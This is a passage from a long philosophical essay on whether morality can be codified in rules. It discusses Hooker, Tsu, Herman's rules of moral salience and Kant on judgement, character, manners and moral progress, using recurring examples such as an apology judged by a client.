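| Promises to do something immoral | The other person asks him not to keep the promise, or he made a foolish promise to himself |
| Cases where there is a good explanation of why the promise does not count | None, but the rule no longer tells anyone when a promise counts |

Particularists can accept the last version because they are happy to use such defaults as rules of thumb. McKeever and Ridge concede that particularism can survive in this form. Tsu expects the more specific versions to become unmanageable, because other rules will have just as many exceptions as the one about promises.

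He may be giving up too early. Under Hooker's own version of the rule, keeping a morally permissible promise always counts in favour of an act if nobody used coercion or deception to get the promise. He explains that an immoral promise is one to harm someone physically, steal, destroy property, break another promise or promote injustice. This deals with most of the cases in the table. The violent man already had a reason not to hurt innocent people, so his forced promise does not need to give him another. And if the other person releases someone from a promise, it is natural to say there is no longer a promise to keep.

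But Hooker keeps his rules short by using words like "coercion" and "injustice". He warns against counting a weak bargaining position as coercion, since people who desperately need a deal would then be unable to make binding promises. Telling hard bargaining from coercion takes moral sensitivity, so a list of rules can be short enough to manage without being codifiable. Hooker does have one principle that avoids moral terms almost entirely, which is that it always counts against an act that it would kill a self-conscious human being against their will, at least if that person is not a physical threat to others. Convincing exceptions are hard to think of. So some of morality is probably codifiable, though perhaps not the parts that Theresa and Colin find difficult.

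Tsu also argues that wise people do not use such rules, even if someone could write them. When he promises to meet his wife for dinner, he does not think to check whether she coerced him. A generalist may say that he checks without noticing. Tsu replies with the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to tell which facts are relevant without examining all of them. In an example of Daniel Dennett's, a robot has to remove a bomb from a wagon before pulling the wagon out of a room, and it is still working through irrelevant facts when the bomb goes off. People do not have this problem, so Tsu concludes that they are not checking lists of exceptions, even unconsciously.

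This argument works against the idea that a mind checks every exception every time. But a mind could instead follow a rule by default and look for exceptions only when something seemed odd, such as Tsu's wife holding a knife. It would still need to recognise what was odd, and rules may not explain how it does that. Tsu's feeling that he simply *sees* he should go to dinner is weak evidence about how his mind reaches that conclusion.

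His best reply is that a wise person needs to notice only the few facts that matter in a given situation, even if infinitely many could matter in one situation or another. Similarly, an experienced art critic can tell what makes a painting work without a list of everything that could make any painting work. This shows that McKeever and Ridge infer too quickly from the reliability of wise people that the morally relevant features form a manageable list, though it doesn't explain how wise people notice the right ones. Other critics reject McKeever and Ridge's idea of wisdom. Schroeder thinks they assume too much of it, and Leibowitz sees it as a skill that can break down in completely new circumstances. This seems right, since a nurse who is very perceptive on her own ward might struggle for months to read patients in a country where people show pain differently.

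### Rules between people

A wise person who could do without rules on her own might still need them when dealing with others. Andy Clark, a connectionist like Churchland, agrees with him that morality has no simple pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms. But he thinks Churchland underrates rules because he overlooks their purpose. In Clark's view, rules summarise past judgements so that people can solve moral problems together, and they do not determine what anyone sees. In one example, Muslim parents ask a school to excuse their daughter from activities that bring her physically close to boys, while the head teacher wants to let the girl decide. Clark thinks each side has to begin by stating the principles behind its position.

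Tsu answers that the parents might explain themselves better with a story or a parable from their scriptures. Dancy similarly thinks two people can argue by comparing the case before them with simpler ones, which can suggest what might be true of this case without proving it. So Clark is wrong if he thinks that discussion cannot begin without principles. Smith reports Onora O'Neill's related worry that people who rely on "mere, sheer perception" will have no way to resolve their disagreements. Smith thinks this is ultimately a caricature of the particularist, and Dancy's comparisons show one way to resolve such disagreements.

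Still, if the school excuses this girl because a parable moved the head teacher, other parents will reasonably ask what reason would be good enough for them, and the school will find it hard to avoid something like a rule. Written rules are also easier to challenge. McKeever and Ridge object that a particularist's sensitivity comes from her local culture and may fail her elsewhere. Tsu replies that rules come from local cultures too, which is true, but an outsider can at least read a rule and object to it. Neither point shows that rules play a role in moral perception itself. Tsu accepts that rules are useful, especially in emergencies, and can do so without giving up particularism.

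Hooker thinks the need for rules counts against particularism more directly. He imagines two farmers, Patty and Gerry, who each want your help with this week's harvest and promise to help with yours next month. You can make a deal with only one of them, and you will go bankrupt if that person lets you down. Neither the law nor fear for their reputation will make them keep their word, and all you know about them is their moral outlook. Gerry follows Ross, so he gives weight to any promise unless it was immoral or obtained by coercion or deception, and he would break this one only for something like a serious danger to a relative or friend. Patty is a consistent particularist, so any fact at all might lead her to give her promise no weight.

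Most people would choose Gerry. Hooker admits that someone who *never* broke a promise would be even easier to trust, but he thinks that person would sometimes act wrongly, so trustworthiness does not show that a moral theory is true. He uses trustworthiness to choose between theories that are otherwise equally plausible, and he assumes that part of the point of morality is to help people cooperate. That assumption is reasonable, but a particularist can reject it.

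Hooker may also be unfair to Patty. She denies that a principle *guarantees* that promises matter, but she could still think they matter in nearly every case she meets. Hooker says that some of his best friends consider themselves particularists and are as dependable as anyone could want. He suspects they do not really live by their theory. Another explanation is that he knows what his friends are like, but he does not let you know what Patty is like.

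### Acts and traits

Patty can accept Dancy's and McDowell's arguments and still think that everybody ought to be honest. In *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*, Constantine Sandis (2021) points out that Dancy's arguments and examples for particularism are all about which actions people have reason to do, so they leave open whether there are general principles about what sort of person to be. Sandis thinks there are, and he combines particularism about acts with general directives about traits, such as "Be kind" and "Be honest". A trait here is a reliable disposition to feel, act and perceive in certain ways.

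On this view, "Be kind" does not mean "Always do the kind thing". Just as a glass that survives a fall onto a pillow is still fragile, a resistance member who lies to a Nazi officer at the door may still be an honest person. People can also do what kindness requires without being kind, like a man who gives money to a beggar to impress a woman he hopes to seduce.

This helps Sandis with a problem that Rebecca Stangl raises for virtue ethics. If the justice of an act can make it worse, as a thoroughgoing particularist will say, it is unclear why anyone should encourage people to be just. Sandis answers that justice as a virtue and justice as a feature of an act are different things that share a name. Someone who buys a present for a dear friend only after checking that it is fair to all her other friends is applying justice where it does not belong. A just person would know not to do this,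 so the example is no objection to being just.

Sandis protects "Be just" from counterexamples by defining the virtue as doing just things when the situation calls for them, but he has no rule for when it does. Sophie-Grace Chappell accuses McDowell of a "lofty refusal" to say much about right and wrong beyond referring people to their moral superiors, and she could make a similar complaint about Sandis. He accepts that his theory does not tell people how to act, but thinks it can show them what a better version of themselves might be like.

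His view also changes the charge against rules. "Be kind" is as general as "Keep your promises", and a Kantian could adopt it, so critics cannot say that general directives have nothing to do with character. They can still say that nobody could apply "Be kind" to judge people by going down a list. If no rule settles which acts kindness requires, counting someone's acts cannot settle whether she is kind. Sandis quotes Montaigne's advice to consider many circumstances, and the whole person who acted, before naming an action. By that standard, a client who ticks off that Colin said sorry, asked about the delay and waited for the answer has done little of what judging him requires.

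McDowell's argument needs extending before it applies to this kind of judgement. Blum objects that McDowell treats moral perception as a way of finding out what to do, and Sandis agrees that people of good character also see and feel things that do not lead to action. When M comes to see D as spontaneous, for example, she isn't recognising a requirement to do anything. But shapelessness may be more plausible for traits than for acts. Kindness can show in a question, a silence, or not laughing at a joke, and it is hard to see what these have in common apart from being kind.

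Dancy's drug example helps the critics more than his conclusion about acts does. He uses it to show that the same appearance can be evidence for opposite beliefs, which is certainly true of evidence about character, such as Ruth's question to the client. A generalist can follow Hooker and say that the full evidence includes Ruth's history as well as her question. But then the client needs to know which parts of that history to include, and she couldn't work that out from any of these rules.

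## Herman's reply: Kantian rules that direct attention

Kant would have expected the client to run out of rules, because he argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that no set of rules can supply everything a person needs to apply it.

### Why rules need judgement

Kant makes the argument in *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of that book that deals with knowledge rather than ethics. He defines judgement there as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. Suppose a doctor learns that patients with a certain illness need a certain drug. She still has to tell whether the man in front of her has the illness. Her teachers could give her another rule for this, perhaps a list of symptoms, but then she has to tell whether his cough is the kind on the list. A rule about coughs would raise the same problem. To treat anyone, she must at some point recognise something without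 a further rule.

Kant concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know his rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them, because he lacks the talent or has had too little practice with examples. Kant says that the lack of this talent is what people ordinarily call stupidity, that it has no remedy, and that learned men often suffer from it. He recommends examples because they sharpen judgement, but warns that they also encourage people to use rules as mere formulas. He compares examples to a go-cart, the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk.

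Rules are still useful, since the list of symptoms helps the doctor even though she has to recognise the cough herself. But anyone who lives by rules must be able to recognise some things without applying one, so a moral theory that consisted only of rules would be incomplete.

Kant's own ethics needs perception for another reason. Someone has to form a maxim before the universalisation test can be applied to it. *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) describes two versions of this objection. Dancy complains that the test can show that acting on a certain maxim is wrong, but not whether a given fact is morally relevant. Elizabeth Anscombe, an English philosopher, imagined a man who poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply. He is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants, and all four descriptions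 are true. A maxim about moving one's arm passes the test easily, but one about fatally poisoning the people in a house does not. Anscombe thought that this made the test useless.

Some Kantians think the problem lies outside ethics proper. Onora O'Neill treats noticing as an "early warning system" that comes before practical judgement, since someone who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to step in. Vaccarino Bremner answers that a person who sees bullying rather than teasing already has a good idea of what to do. This seems right, and O'Neill's reply doesn't help with the pump anyway, because the man deciding whether to work it has to describe to himself what he is deciding about.

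### From situation to verdict

Barbara Herman, an American Kantian, accepts that the test is not enough on its own. In "The Practice of Moral Judgment" (1985), she argues that people come to a situation already knowing roughly what kinds of thing matter in it. They know this from learned "rules of moral salience", which pick out the features that need moral attention. Tsu gives each rule the form "x is morally salient", where x is a feature describable in non-moral terms. He supposes that Herman's list would include lying, stealing, helping others and intentionally ending a life.

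Here is how the rules would work for Kant's man who needs a loan:

1. **Situation.** He is in a friend's kitchen. He needs money, he knows he can never repay it, and the friend has savings and a new kettle.
2. **Salient feature.** He learned as a child that deceiving people matters, so what stands out among these facts is that he would be deceiving his friend.
3. **Maxim.** He would get the money he needs by promising to repay it, though he knows he never will.
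4. **Test.** He asks whether he could will this maxim as a law for everyone, and finds that such promises would then no longer get anybody a loan.
5. **Verdict.** He may not make the promise.

Now suppose another man grew up among people who saw nothing remarkable in deceiving a lender. He mainly notices that his friend has plenty and he has nothing, so he thinks his maxim is to ask friends for money when he needs it and they can spare it. That maxim passes the test, and he makes the same false promise. The test worked properly on the maxim he gave it. His mistake was failing to notice, before he applied the test, that the deception mattered.

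The rules do not contain verdicts. Vaccarino Bremner quotes Herman's remark that they are "not themselves moral rules", and explains that people acquire them through socialisation and moral training, so they depend on culture. This raises a worry about the slave-owning town, where children learn that a slave's pain is not worth noticing. Herman's answer is that the rules must meet Kant's requirement to treat humanity always as an end, so a town whose rules leave out the pain of slaves has bad rules, even if everyone there agrees on them. This gives her theory an advantage over particularism, because particularists can say that the townspeople see badly but have no general standard to appeal to. But the townspeople could apply Kant's requirement only if they already saw slaves as persons.

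It is also unclear where the standard gets its authority. According to Vaccarino Bremner, Herman traces the rules to what Kant calls the fact of reason, people's awareness that the moral law binds them. This awareness makes them conscious of themselves as moral agents, and so of the features that mark human agency. Vaccarino Bremner objects that Kant introduces the fact of reason while working toward the formula of universal law, and that by "moral law" he may mean only that formula. In that case, Herman would be trying to derive the rules from the test that needs them. This is mainly an objection to Herman's reading of Kant. Someone less concerned with Kant's text could base the rules directly on respect for persons.

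### Moral literacy

*Moral Literacy* (Herman 1997), a pair of lectures given at Stanford, describes what a child learns in her moral upbringing as "a basic, learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge in judgment and action". Nobody teaches this by handing a child a list of salient features. Herman would not call a man musically literate if he knew when every famous opera was first performed but couldn't tell Verdi from Mozart by ear. Similarly, a person could know plenty of moral facts and be unable to use them. Children don't pick up literacy just by living among other people, as they do speech, so it has to be taught deliberately. It also comes in degrees, and those who have some of it can usually acquire more.

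Parents pass on their faults as well as their virtues, so people can reach adulthood with a character that falls short of what morality requires. Theresa, for example, may have grown up in a family that treated every complaint as weakness. Herman thinks we can often say that a morally literate person has a reason to act as she ought even if she does not see that reason. *Herman on Moral Literacy* (2011) reports Herman's claim that Kantians can explain better than followers of David Hume why we hold people responsible for flaws that come from their upbringing. It then asks how closely moral literacy is related to the basic moral capacity beneath it. If Theresa has the capacity but nobody taught her to recognise pain, blaming her may seem like blaming someone who never went to school for being unable to read. Theresa is worse off in one way, because people who cannot read usually know it, while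 she may not know that she fails to recognise pain.

Herman concedes a good deal to Kant's critics about motives. Philosophers usually read Kant as evaluating actions first and motives separately, and she thinks this reading leaves it unclear why anyone who cares about morality should want people to have the motive of duty. Hume can explain why motives matter, because he thinks praise for an action is really praise for the character it reveals. Herman's example is parenthood, where what parents owe a child can't be reduced to a set of required acts. A family's failure to provide the necessities of life can be tragic without being anyone's moral failing. Herman's view here is close to Murdoch's: what matters is the parents' attention, including how they consider the child's needs, how urgent those needs feel to them and how they experience failure.

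But Herman departs from Hume for two reasons. First, gratitude, generosity and industry may all be good motives, but nothing ensures that one person can have them all. If the virtues of a good parent conflict with those of a good entrepreneur, a society may assign one set to women and the other to men, which is convenient but hardly a moral solution. Second, people need shared standards to keep their judgements stable, and these standards can serve the interests of the rich and powerful. For example, the standards might count giving to a large organised charity as moral concern, but not giving spare change to a beggar. People will find explanations for the distinction, some of which will be excuses. Herman therefore tries to defend an essentially Kantian moral motive that avoids these problems.

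"Rule" may no longer be the right word for what a morally literate person has. Metapsychology's review of *Moral Literacy*, Herman's 2007 collection of essays on the subject, describes moral literacy as a "second nature" of conceptual, emotional and motivational capacities, and says that acquiring it takes more than learning rules. This helps Herman with Kant's argument about judgement. If rules of salience were sentences that people consulted, people would need judgement to apply them, and the regress would begin again. If the rules are trained habits of noticing, the deception stands out to the man in the kitchen without his consulting anything. These habits still resemble rules because parents can put them into words to teach them, and other people can criticise them.

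Formosa (2021), in *A Kantian Approach to Education for Moral Sensitivity*, argues that Herman exaggerates what rules can do when people formulate them in advance and consult them consciously. He also thinks she defines moral sensitivity too narrowly and underplays emotion and communication. Someone who has cultivated her sympathy may notice at once that a person is suffering, while someone who hasn't may notice too late. Anger, by contrast, can keep people from noticing anything else. This is a good objection to consulting a list of rules, but habits of noticing can include habits of feeling. *Psychologies of Moral Perceivers* (1998) draws on cognitive science to argue that people use at least two abilities to identify what matters morally, one analytic and abstract, the other embodied and suited to concrete situations. Herman could reply that her rules train both abilities.

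Brewer (2001), in *Rethinking our Maxims*, agrees that virtue requires internalised patterns of awareness, but thinks Kantians would have to rethink what a maxim is. If what someone notices is part of her virtue, a maxim that describes only what she decided to do omits part of that virtue.

### Yellow shoelaces

Tsu argues that Herman's list is bound to be too short. People have finite minds, so they can learn only finitely many rules, but almost anything can matter morally in the right circumstances, including things no sensible list would mention. The colour of a man's shoelaces hardly ever matters, but it does in Tsu's example, where he has promised his girlfriend that he will wear yellow ones on their next date. Even its being Tuesday can matter, if Tuesday is the funeral of a friend who died saving your life in a war.

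Herman might reply that only the promise is salient, not the laces. Tsu thinks this would commit her to saying that a man could take promises seriously but see no moral importance in what he has promised. He calls this odd state of mind "abstract commitment", a phrase from Brewer, and notes that Herman herself seems to reject it.

She would do better to say that the laces are salient *because* of the promise. A child who learns to attend to what she has promised has learned one rule, and it covers shoelaces, library books and anything else she may promise, just as one method of addition covers sums nobody has done yet. A rule about gratitude could cover the funeral in the same way. A finite list of rules can therefore pick out an unlimited number of features, so Tsu's argument from the size of the list fails.

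Tsu expects this reply and answers that the man, however committed, may be too tired after work to notice his laces, though he would change them as soon as his girlfriend reminded him. But tiredness dulls every kind of sensitivity, including the kind McDowell describes, so it is not a problem specific to rules.

Theresa is a harder case for Herman because she is alert and accepts a duty to Julio, but still misses what that duty makes important. Herman can reply that Theresa never properly internalised the rule. But if people count as having internalised a rule only when they notice what it covers, the rule no longer explains why they notice it. Herman needs an independent sign that someone has internalised the rule, such as what she tells her children to watch for or how she responds to correction, and Theresa might do well on both.

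### Blood tests and bluffing

Herman could concede that her rules are not enough and claim only that people need them. Tsu answers with McDowell's idea that people raised in a particular way of life can simply see what matters, as they can hear whether a remark is an assertion, an appeal or an explanation. If the things that matter have no common shape, as McDowell suspects, then people do not need a rule to see them. Tsu supports this with features that usually matter but sometimes do not. His examples are the pain of a blood test, lies in the game of Bluffing, a three-year-old who helps a classmate build a toy castle, and a two-year-old who gropes her grandmother's bottom.

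Herman agrees that her rules have exceptions. In a passage Tsu quotes, she says that rules for guiding a normal person's perception cannot be very complex, so they leave out exceptions that a rule for reaching a judgement would need. Tsu thinks this concession undermines her theory, because a person who relies on such a rule may see moral importance where there is none, which he calls "moral hallucination". He adds that the rules very often merely summarise what people already perceive.

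The charge of hallucination depends on what "salient" means. If it means that a feature counts for or against an act, then a rule that makes every lie salient is false in Bluffing. If it means only that the feature deserves attention, the rule does little harm there. A new player may feel uneasy as she claims to have three kings, remember that everyone at the table has agreed to bluffing, and carry on. This weaker meaning fits Herman's theory, because the agent forms a maxim, tests it and reaches a verdict only after noticing what is salient. It also fits the blood test, where the pain still gives the nurse a reason to be gentle.

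Even so, people can look too hard for moral considerations. Kant calls people "fantastically virtuous" if they allow nothing to be morally indifferent, and Formosa treats this as oversensitivity, which is also a failure to see what matters. A player who examined his conscience before every bluff might be too preoccupied to notice that the woman opposite could not afford to lose. The grandmother has no need to consider whether the toddler has wronged her. So people must be able to tell when a rule of salience is not worth following, and Kant's regress shows that they cannot do this by rules alone. Tsu is right to that extent. Herman's claim that the rules "constitute the structure of moral sensitivity" is too strong if she means that they explain all of it.

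Vaccarino Bremner thinks Kant has a better explanation of how people deal with features that no rule covers. In what Kant calls determining judgement, a person starts with a rule and asks what falls under it. In reflective judgement, she starts with a particular and looks for a rule or concept to fit it. Suppose a manager has always asked whether an employee can do his job today. He then meets an employee whose pain comes and goes, realises that he has been asking the wrong question, and changes his principle. Kant discusses reflective judgement mainly in connection with beauty and with purposes in nature, so Vaccarino Bremner is extending his theory. Her extension explains how rules can improve, which Herman also needs to explain, but not why this employee made the manager stop and think when Julio had no such effect on Theresa.

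Herman's later work allows exceptions more readily. According to a review of her book *The Moral Habitat* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she shows that the values behind Kant's principles call for considerable flexibility in applying them. Particularists who accept rules of thumb could agree with much of this, but they would still disagree with her about whether something general, such as respect for persons, determines which rules of thumb are good.

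### Could the rules pick out character?

All these cases are about what someone should do. Formosa quotes Herman as saying that the rules help a person find the features of "his circumstances or of his proposed actions" that need moral attention. Colin's client has little to decide, except perhaps whether to use the firm again. But judging someone is also an action, and people can do it carelessly or unfairly. A Kantian could therefore have rules of salience for judging people too.

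A rule about manner is fairly easy to write. For example, it matters whether someone who apologises is paying attention to the person he has wronged. This rule meets Herman's standard, since ignoring the client while apologising to her is hardly treating her as an end. Formosa finds further support in Kant, arguing that people who help with sympathy and show it in their voice, face and body express their sense of the other person's worth. He counts reading such expressions as a moral skill. A father who tells his son to look at his sister when he says sorry is teaching the boy some of this. With the rule in mind, the client would notice Colin's phone, but she would still have to judge whether he was indifferent to her or waiting for news of his daughter's operation.

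Presence fits the form of these rules less well. The rules work by making a few things stand out, whereas what Ruth is like as a whole includes her silences, her jokes and the way they go together. A rule that made everything about her salient would pick out nothing. Someone could write separate rules about silence, tone and posture, but a client who followed them all might end up with a list of Ruth's features without knowing what she was like. *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension* contrasts registering moral properties with exploring a particular person, and a list helps much more with registering than with exploring.

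Herman's rules could still help by directing the observer's attention to herself. M might have learned as a girl that jealousy matters when a mother judges the woman her son has married. That rule would give her a reason to look again at D, as she eventually did, though it would not show her that D was spontaneous rather than undignified.

A rule about progress might be that it matters whether a person used to behave worse. Ruth's past is not part of the situation in front of the client, so the rule could at most lead the client to ask Ruth's colleagues. After they told her that Ruth had blamed other people for years, the client would still have to decide what to make of Ruth's question.

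Moral literacy is more useful for describing what may have changed in Ruth. A wrong address on an order once made her think of everyone else who had handled it, and now it makes her think of the client's lost week. If literacy comes in degrees, she has become more literate, and this could happen before she did anything differently. Herman's theory therefore has room for the kind of inner change Murdoch described in M. But a swindler can also get better at noticing distress, and use that skill to decide when to cheat someone. Herman can deny that the swindler is morally literate, since literacy includes using moral knowledge in action. Still, a client who saw only the question and the patient wait could not tell him from Ruth. Kant would look for the difference in their dispositions, the deepest principles on which they adopt their other maxims, but he doubted that people could be certain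 even of their own dispositions.

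## Kant on character, manner and moral progress

Kant admired people despite his doubts. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he describes how he feels in front of a humble, plain man whose character is more upright than his own.

### The humble man

Kant starts from the French writer Fontenelle's remark that he bowed before great men but his mind did not. Kant says his own mind bows before the humble man whether he wants it to or not, even if he holds his head high to remind the man of Kant's superior rank. He calls this feeling respect and thinks people can have it only for persons. They may love a horse, fear a volcano, or admire a man for his jokes, courage or power, but none of these feelings is respect.

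Kant says that he *perceives* the man's uprightness, and the respect follows at once. He does not work out the man's maxims or count his good deeds, and nothing here resembles the universalisation test.

Kant's explanation partly qualifies this. The man's example humbles him because it shows him a law that he has not lived up to, so his respect is "properly speaking" for that law. He adds that he would feel it even if he knew he was just as upright, because he knows his own faults but not the other man's, which makes the other man look better to him. By Kant's own account, then, people who inspire this respect tend to look better than they are. He also says that moral feeling does not help people judge actions, because its role is to move them to act on the law. The passage is good evidence that people have strong impressions of character, but not that the impressions are accurate.

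Kant noticed that people can also be too harsh. Respect is uncomfortable, so they look for some fault that will lighten its burden, even in the dead. He says most of Voltaire's admirers stop respecting him as soon as they think they have learned, from any source, that his character was bad. If Colin heard how well Ruth had apologised and said she was pretending, Kant would have reason to distrust him, much as M came to distrust her own jealous view of D.

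### Sympathy and good manners

The poet Friedrich Schiller accepted the main doctrines of Kant's ethics, but complained that Kant presented duty with a severity that frightened all the Graces away. Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) partly answers this complaint, because it includes duties about how people feel and how they treat each other in company.

One of these is a duty of sympathy. Kant distinguishes catching other people's feelings, which he compares to the spread of warmth or a contagious disease, from the will to share in them. Only the second can be a duty, because people don't choose which feelings they catch. Gregory (2022), in *Kant's Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved*, draws on Melissa Seymour Fahmy's account of how the two are related. On this account, people have a direct duty to take an active part in what happens to others, which includes communicating openly with them,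 and an indirect duty to cultivate their natural sympathy as a means to this. Kant says that people should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or places where the poor live just to spare themselves painful feelings.

This partly explains how a Kantian could become more perceptive. Theresa, who could not grasp how much pain Julio was in, would have a duty to go and see how he gets through a working day. She might still fail to understand, but she could not claim she had no way to learn. Formosa finds a similar idea in Kant's remark that someone who makes a habit of helping people gradually comes to love them.

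Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that duties like this require people to adopt certain ends rather than perform a list of acts, and that nobody has a right to compel anyone to fulfil them. Although the client may be able to make the printing firm pay for her lost week, she cannot make Ruth or Colin care about it.

Kant discusses manners in a short appendix on the virtues of social life. He says that people have a duty to "join the graces with virtue", and his examples include affability, sociability, courtesy, hospitality and gentleness in disagreeing without quarrelling. He says these are only tokens, which create a beautiful illusion of virtue that deceives nobody because everyone knows how to take it. They also encourage other people to respond in kind and help to make virtue widely loved.

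Patrick Frierson calls this a duty to be polite. Gregory thinks Kant also asks people to bring their society's standards of good behaviour closer to what morality requires. On this reading, someone can be well mannered by local standards and still need to improve those standards. Kant warns that people who care too much about respectability mistake what is merely unusual for what is wrong. M's early complaints about D's accent and clothes are a fair example of this mistake.

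So Kant does take manner into account. Colin owed his client some courtesy and failed to show it. But if everyone has a duty to be courteous whatever they feel, courtesy is weak evidence of character. Ruth's patient wait may show only the good manners that anyone owes a client. Colin's use of his phone seems more revealing because he omitted even the outward signs of courtesy, although checking for news of his daughter's operation would excuse him.

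Kantians disagree about whether the right feelings are part of virtue or only help people to do their duty. *Kant, emotion and autism* (Dineen, 2018) contrasts Thomas Hill and Adam Cureton, who treat feelings mostly as aids, with Nancy Sherman, who thinks a moral response without the appropriate emotion lacks something morally significant. A note in which Kant replies to Schiller supports Sherman's view. Kant says that a heart happy in doing its duty is a sign of genuine virtue, and that fearful, dejected obedience always hides a hatred of the law. He is equally suspicious of sinners who torment themselves, because they usually regret only having been imprudent.

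Dineen sides with Hill and Cureton, partly because a theory that makes virtue depend on emotion may exclude some autistic people. She imagines Anne, an autistic girl who is afraid of music and dancing and breaks the CD her teacher bought for a class party. Anne may feel sorry that her classmates are upset without understanding why they are, since she cannot see how anyone could want to dance. A teacher who judged by Anne's bewildered face might wrongly conclude that she did not care. Dineen is writing about moral education, but clients who judge a man indifferent from how he apologises could make the same mistake.

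### A change of heart

Kant's fullest discussion of how people become morally better is in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793). He distinguishes a man of good morals from a morally good man and says that they may behave in exactly the same way. Someone who tells the truth only because keeping lies consistent is tiring has a good "empirical character", since his conduct is what it should be, but a bad "intelligible character", because he would lie if lying were easier.

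The two men differ in their dispositions. Kant thinks that everyone cares about both morality and their own happiness, so whether a person is good or bad depends on which they put first. A good person puts morality first and pursues his own happiness only when that is right, while a bad person does what is right only when it suits him.

People can improve their conduct without changing this order of priority. Kant mentions a drinker who becomes temperate for his health, a liar who becomes honest for his reputation, and an unjust man who becomes fair for peace or profit. Such a change of practices may take years. To become morally good, a person has to reverse the order of priority, which Kant describes as a revolution in the disposition and a kind of rebirth. Old habits and desires survive this revolution, so the person then has to reform them gradually. According to the Internet Encyclopedia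 of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, Kant thinks this gradual reform has no basis without the revolution. He complains that people usually fight their vices one by one and leave the common root alone.

Such a revolution is hard to place in time. Kant holds that the disposition does not exist in time, but a change from bad to good seems to need a before and an after. He admits that nobody can understand how a bad person makes himself good, but insists that it must be possible because people have a duty to do it. In *The Change of Heart, Moral Character and Moral Reform*, Damstra (2023) defends him against the charge that the theory is fundamentally obscure, arguing that a person can choose a disposition outside time and also become good through a continuous struggle. Kant himself says that the two descriptions fit two points of view. God sees the whole of a person's endless progress at once and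 can count him as good already, while human beings see only the struggle.

If Ruth has changed in this way, nobody could say when. People can observe her conduct over the years, and Kant specifies what they may conclude from it. A man who has watched good principles steadily improve his life for long enough may *conjecture* that his disposition has improved, and may reasonably *hope* to go on improving, but one who keeps making good resolutions and falling back, each time a little further, has no reasonable ground for that hope. Neither man can be certain. Someone who repents on his deathbed is in a worse position than either, because he has no time left to find out whether he meant it.

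Kant also rejects the proverb "All's well that ends well" as a way of judging a life. A person has to infer his disposition from everything he has done, and the reproaches he earned in his bad years may count as much as the approval he has earned since. A change of heart also does not cancel what he owes for earlier wrongs. Ruth may be a different person morally, but on this view she still owes something to the colleagues she used to blame.

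Murdoch's complaint that Kant abhors history is therefore only partly right. Kant denies that a person's disposition has a history, but he accepts only the person's history as evidence of it. By his standard, a client who sees a single apology has almost no evidence of the disposition behind it.

These passages are about a man judging himself, so applying them to judgments of other people takes an extra step. Ruth's colleagues know less than she does about what she was thinking when she admitted a mistake. But they may be better judges in one respect, since Kant says that people are most easily deceived about what promotes their good opinion of themselves.

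### What nobody can see

In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that experience cannot establish with certainty a single case in which someone acted purely from duty. Even if a man examines himself as strictly as he can and finds no motive except duty strong enough to explain a sacrifice he made, hidden self-love may have been the real cause. Kant adds in *Religion* that the depths of a person's own heart are inscrutable to him. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that people should draw a veil over others' faults by judging them gently and keeping the judgements to themselves, and that they should not spy on anyone's morals.

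Kant's claims are consistent if perceiving a pattern in someone's conduct is different from knowing the reason for it. He perceives the humble man's lasting uprightness, which may or may not come from a good disposition. Kant says that people can infer a disposition from outward experience, though not reliably. He also suggests that if a teacher lives exactly as he tells others to live and there is no evidence against him, it is only fair to credit him with a pure disposition. This presumption in the teacher's favour, like the one a court grants a defendant, fits the duty to judge people gently.

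One clause about the humble man is harder to reconcile with the rest. Kant says that he sees "proved by fact" that people can obey the moral law. But if the man might be honest only for his reputation, his example shows that people can do what the law requires, not that they can do it because it is right. Kant does not need this proof, since he thinks people can do whatever duty commands even if nobody has ever done it. It seems best to treat the clause as carelessly worded. Kant also makes the surprising claim in *Religion* that even children can detect the slightest trace of an impure motive. This is less of a problem, because he is discussing lessons in which children judge examples of good men by their actual motives, and a teacher can tell the class what those were.

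The duty to veil people's faults can also hide their moral progress. Ruth has improved by losing certain faults, so her colleagues could not tell the client about her progress without exposing those faults. If they keep quiet, Ruth won't be known for the rest of her career as the woman who used to blame everybody, but the client will never know how much she has improved. An employer considering putting Ruth in charge of other people has a better reason than the client to ask about her faults. Kant mainly objects to gossip and the pleasure people take in it, so a Kantian could probably allow an honest reference.

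These doubts also give the defender of rules a better argument than any in the first round of replies. Kant points out that a human court tries a single offence, not the offender's general disposition, which only someone who could see into the heart could judge. Perhaps moral rules concentrate on acts for the same reason. Other people can establish whether Colin apologised, and he can dispute what they say, but neither is possible with what he is like deep down. A person who condemns him for that claims knowledge she doesn't have.

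This is a good argument against punishing people for their characters. It has less force elsewhere, because people have to decide whom to marry, whom to employ and who may look after their children, and they cannot judge this from single acts alone. Kant's own standard of conjecture and reasonable hope would serve them better than his demand for certainty.

### Maxims as policies

Onora O'Neill's more ambitious defence of Kant begins with his term "maxim". She takes a person's maxim to be the principle underlying their specific intentions, not the intention behind each particular act. In her example, a host who offers a visitor coffee intends to choose this mug, add the milk and stir, but all these intentions serve the maxim of making the visitor welcome. The same host might act on that maxim tomorrow by turning the music down. Because such principles underlie people's plans, people may not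 know what their own maxims are.

O'Neill concludes that Kant offers "primarily an ethic of virtue rather than an ethic of rules". Robert Louden replies in *Kant's Virtue Ethics* that Kant's actual position falls between her reading and the familiar one, because Kant wanted to assess people's discrete acts as well as their plans of life. The texts support Louden. The borrower's maxim in the *Groundwork*, to get money by a false promise, is hardly a plan of life, while the disposition in *Religion* is more general than any policy about visitors. Kant also says in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (another English title for the *Groundwork*) that the will "constitutes what is called character".

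Talbot Brewer takes the idea further in "Maxims and Virtues", where a maxim includes a way of seeing things. To hold the maxim of making visitors welcome is partly to see a visitor's hesitation at the door as a reason to say something. If so, M's new way of seeing D could be part of her maxim, and a Kantian would no longer have to say that her maxim stayed the same. The difficulty is that people have far less control over how they see things than over what they decide. Brewer recognises that making awareness part of virtue raises questions about what people are morally responsible for, and on what grounds.

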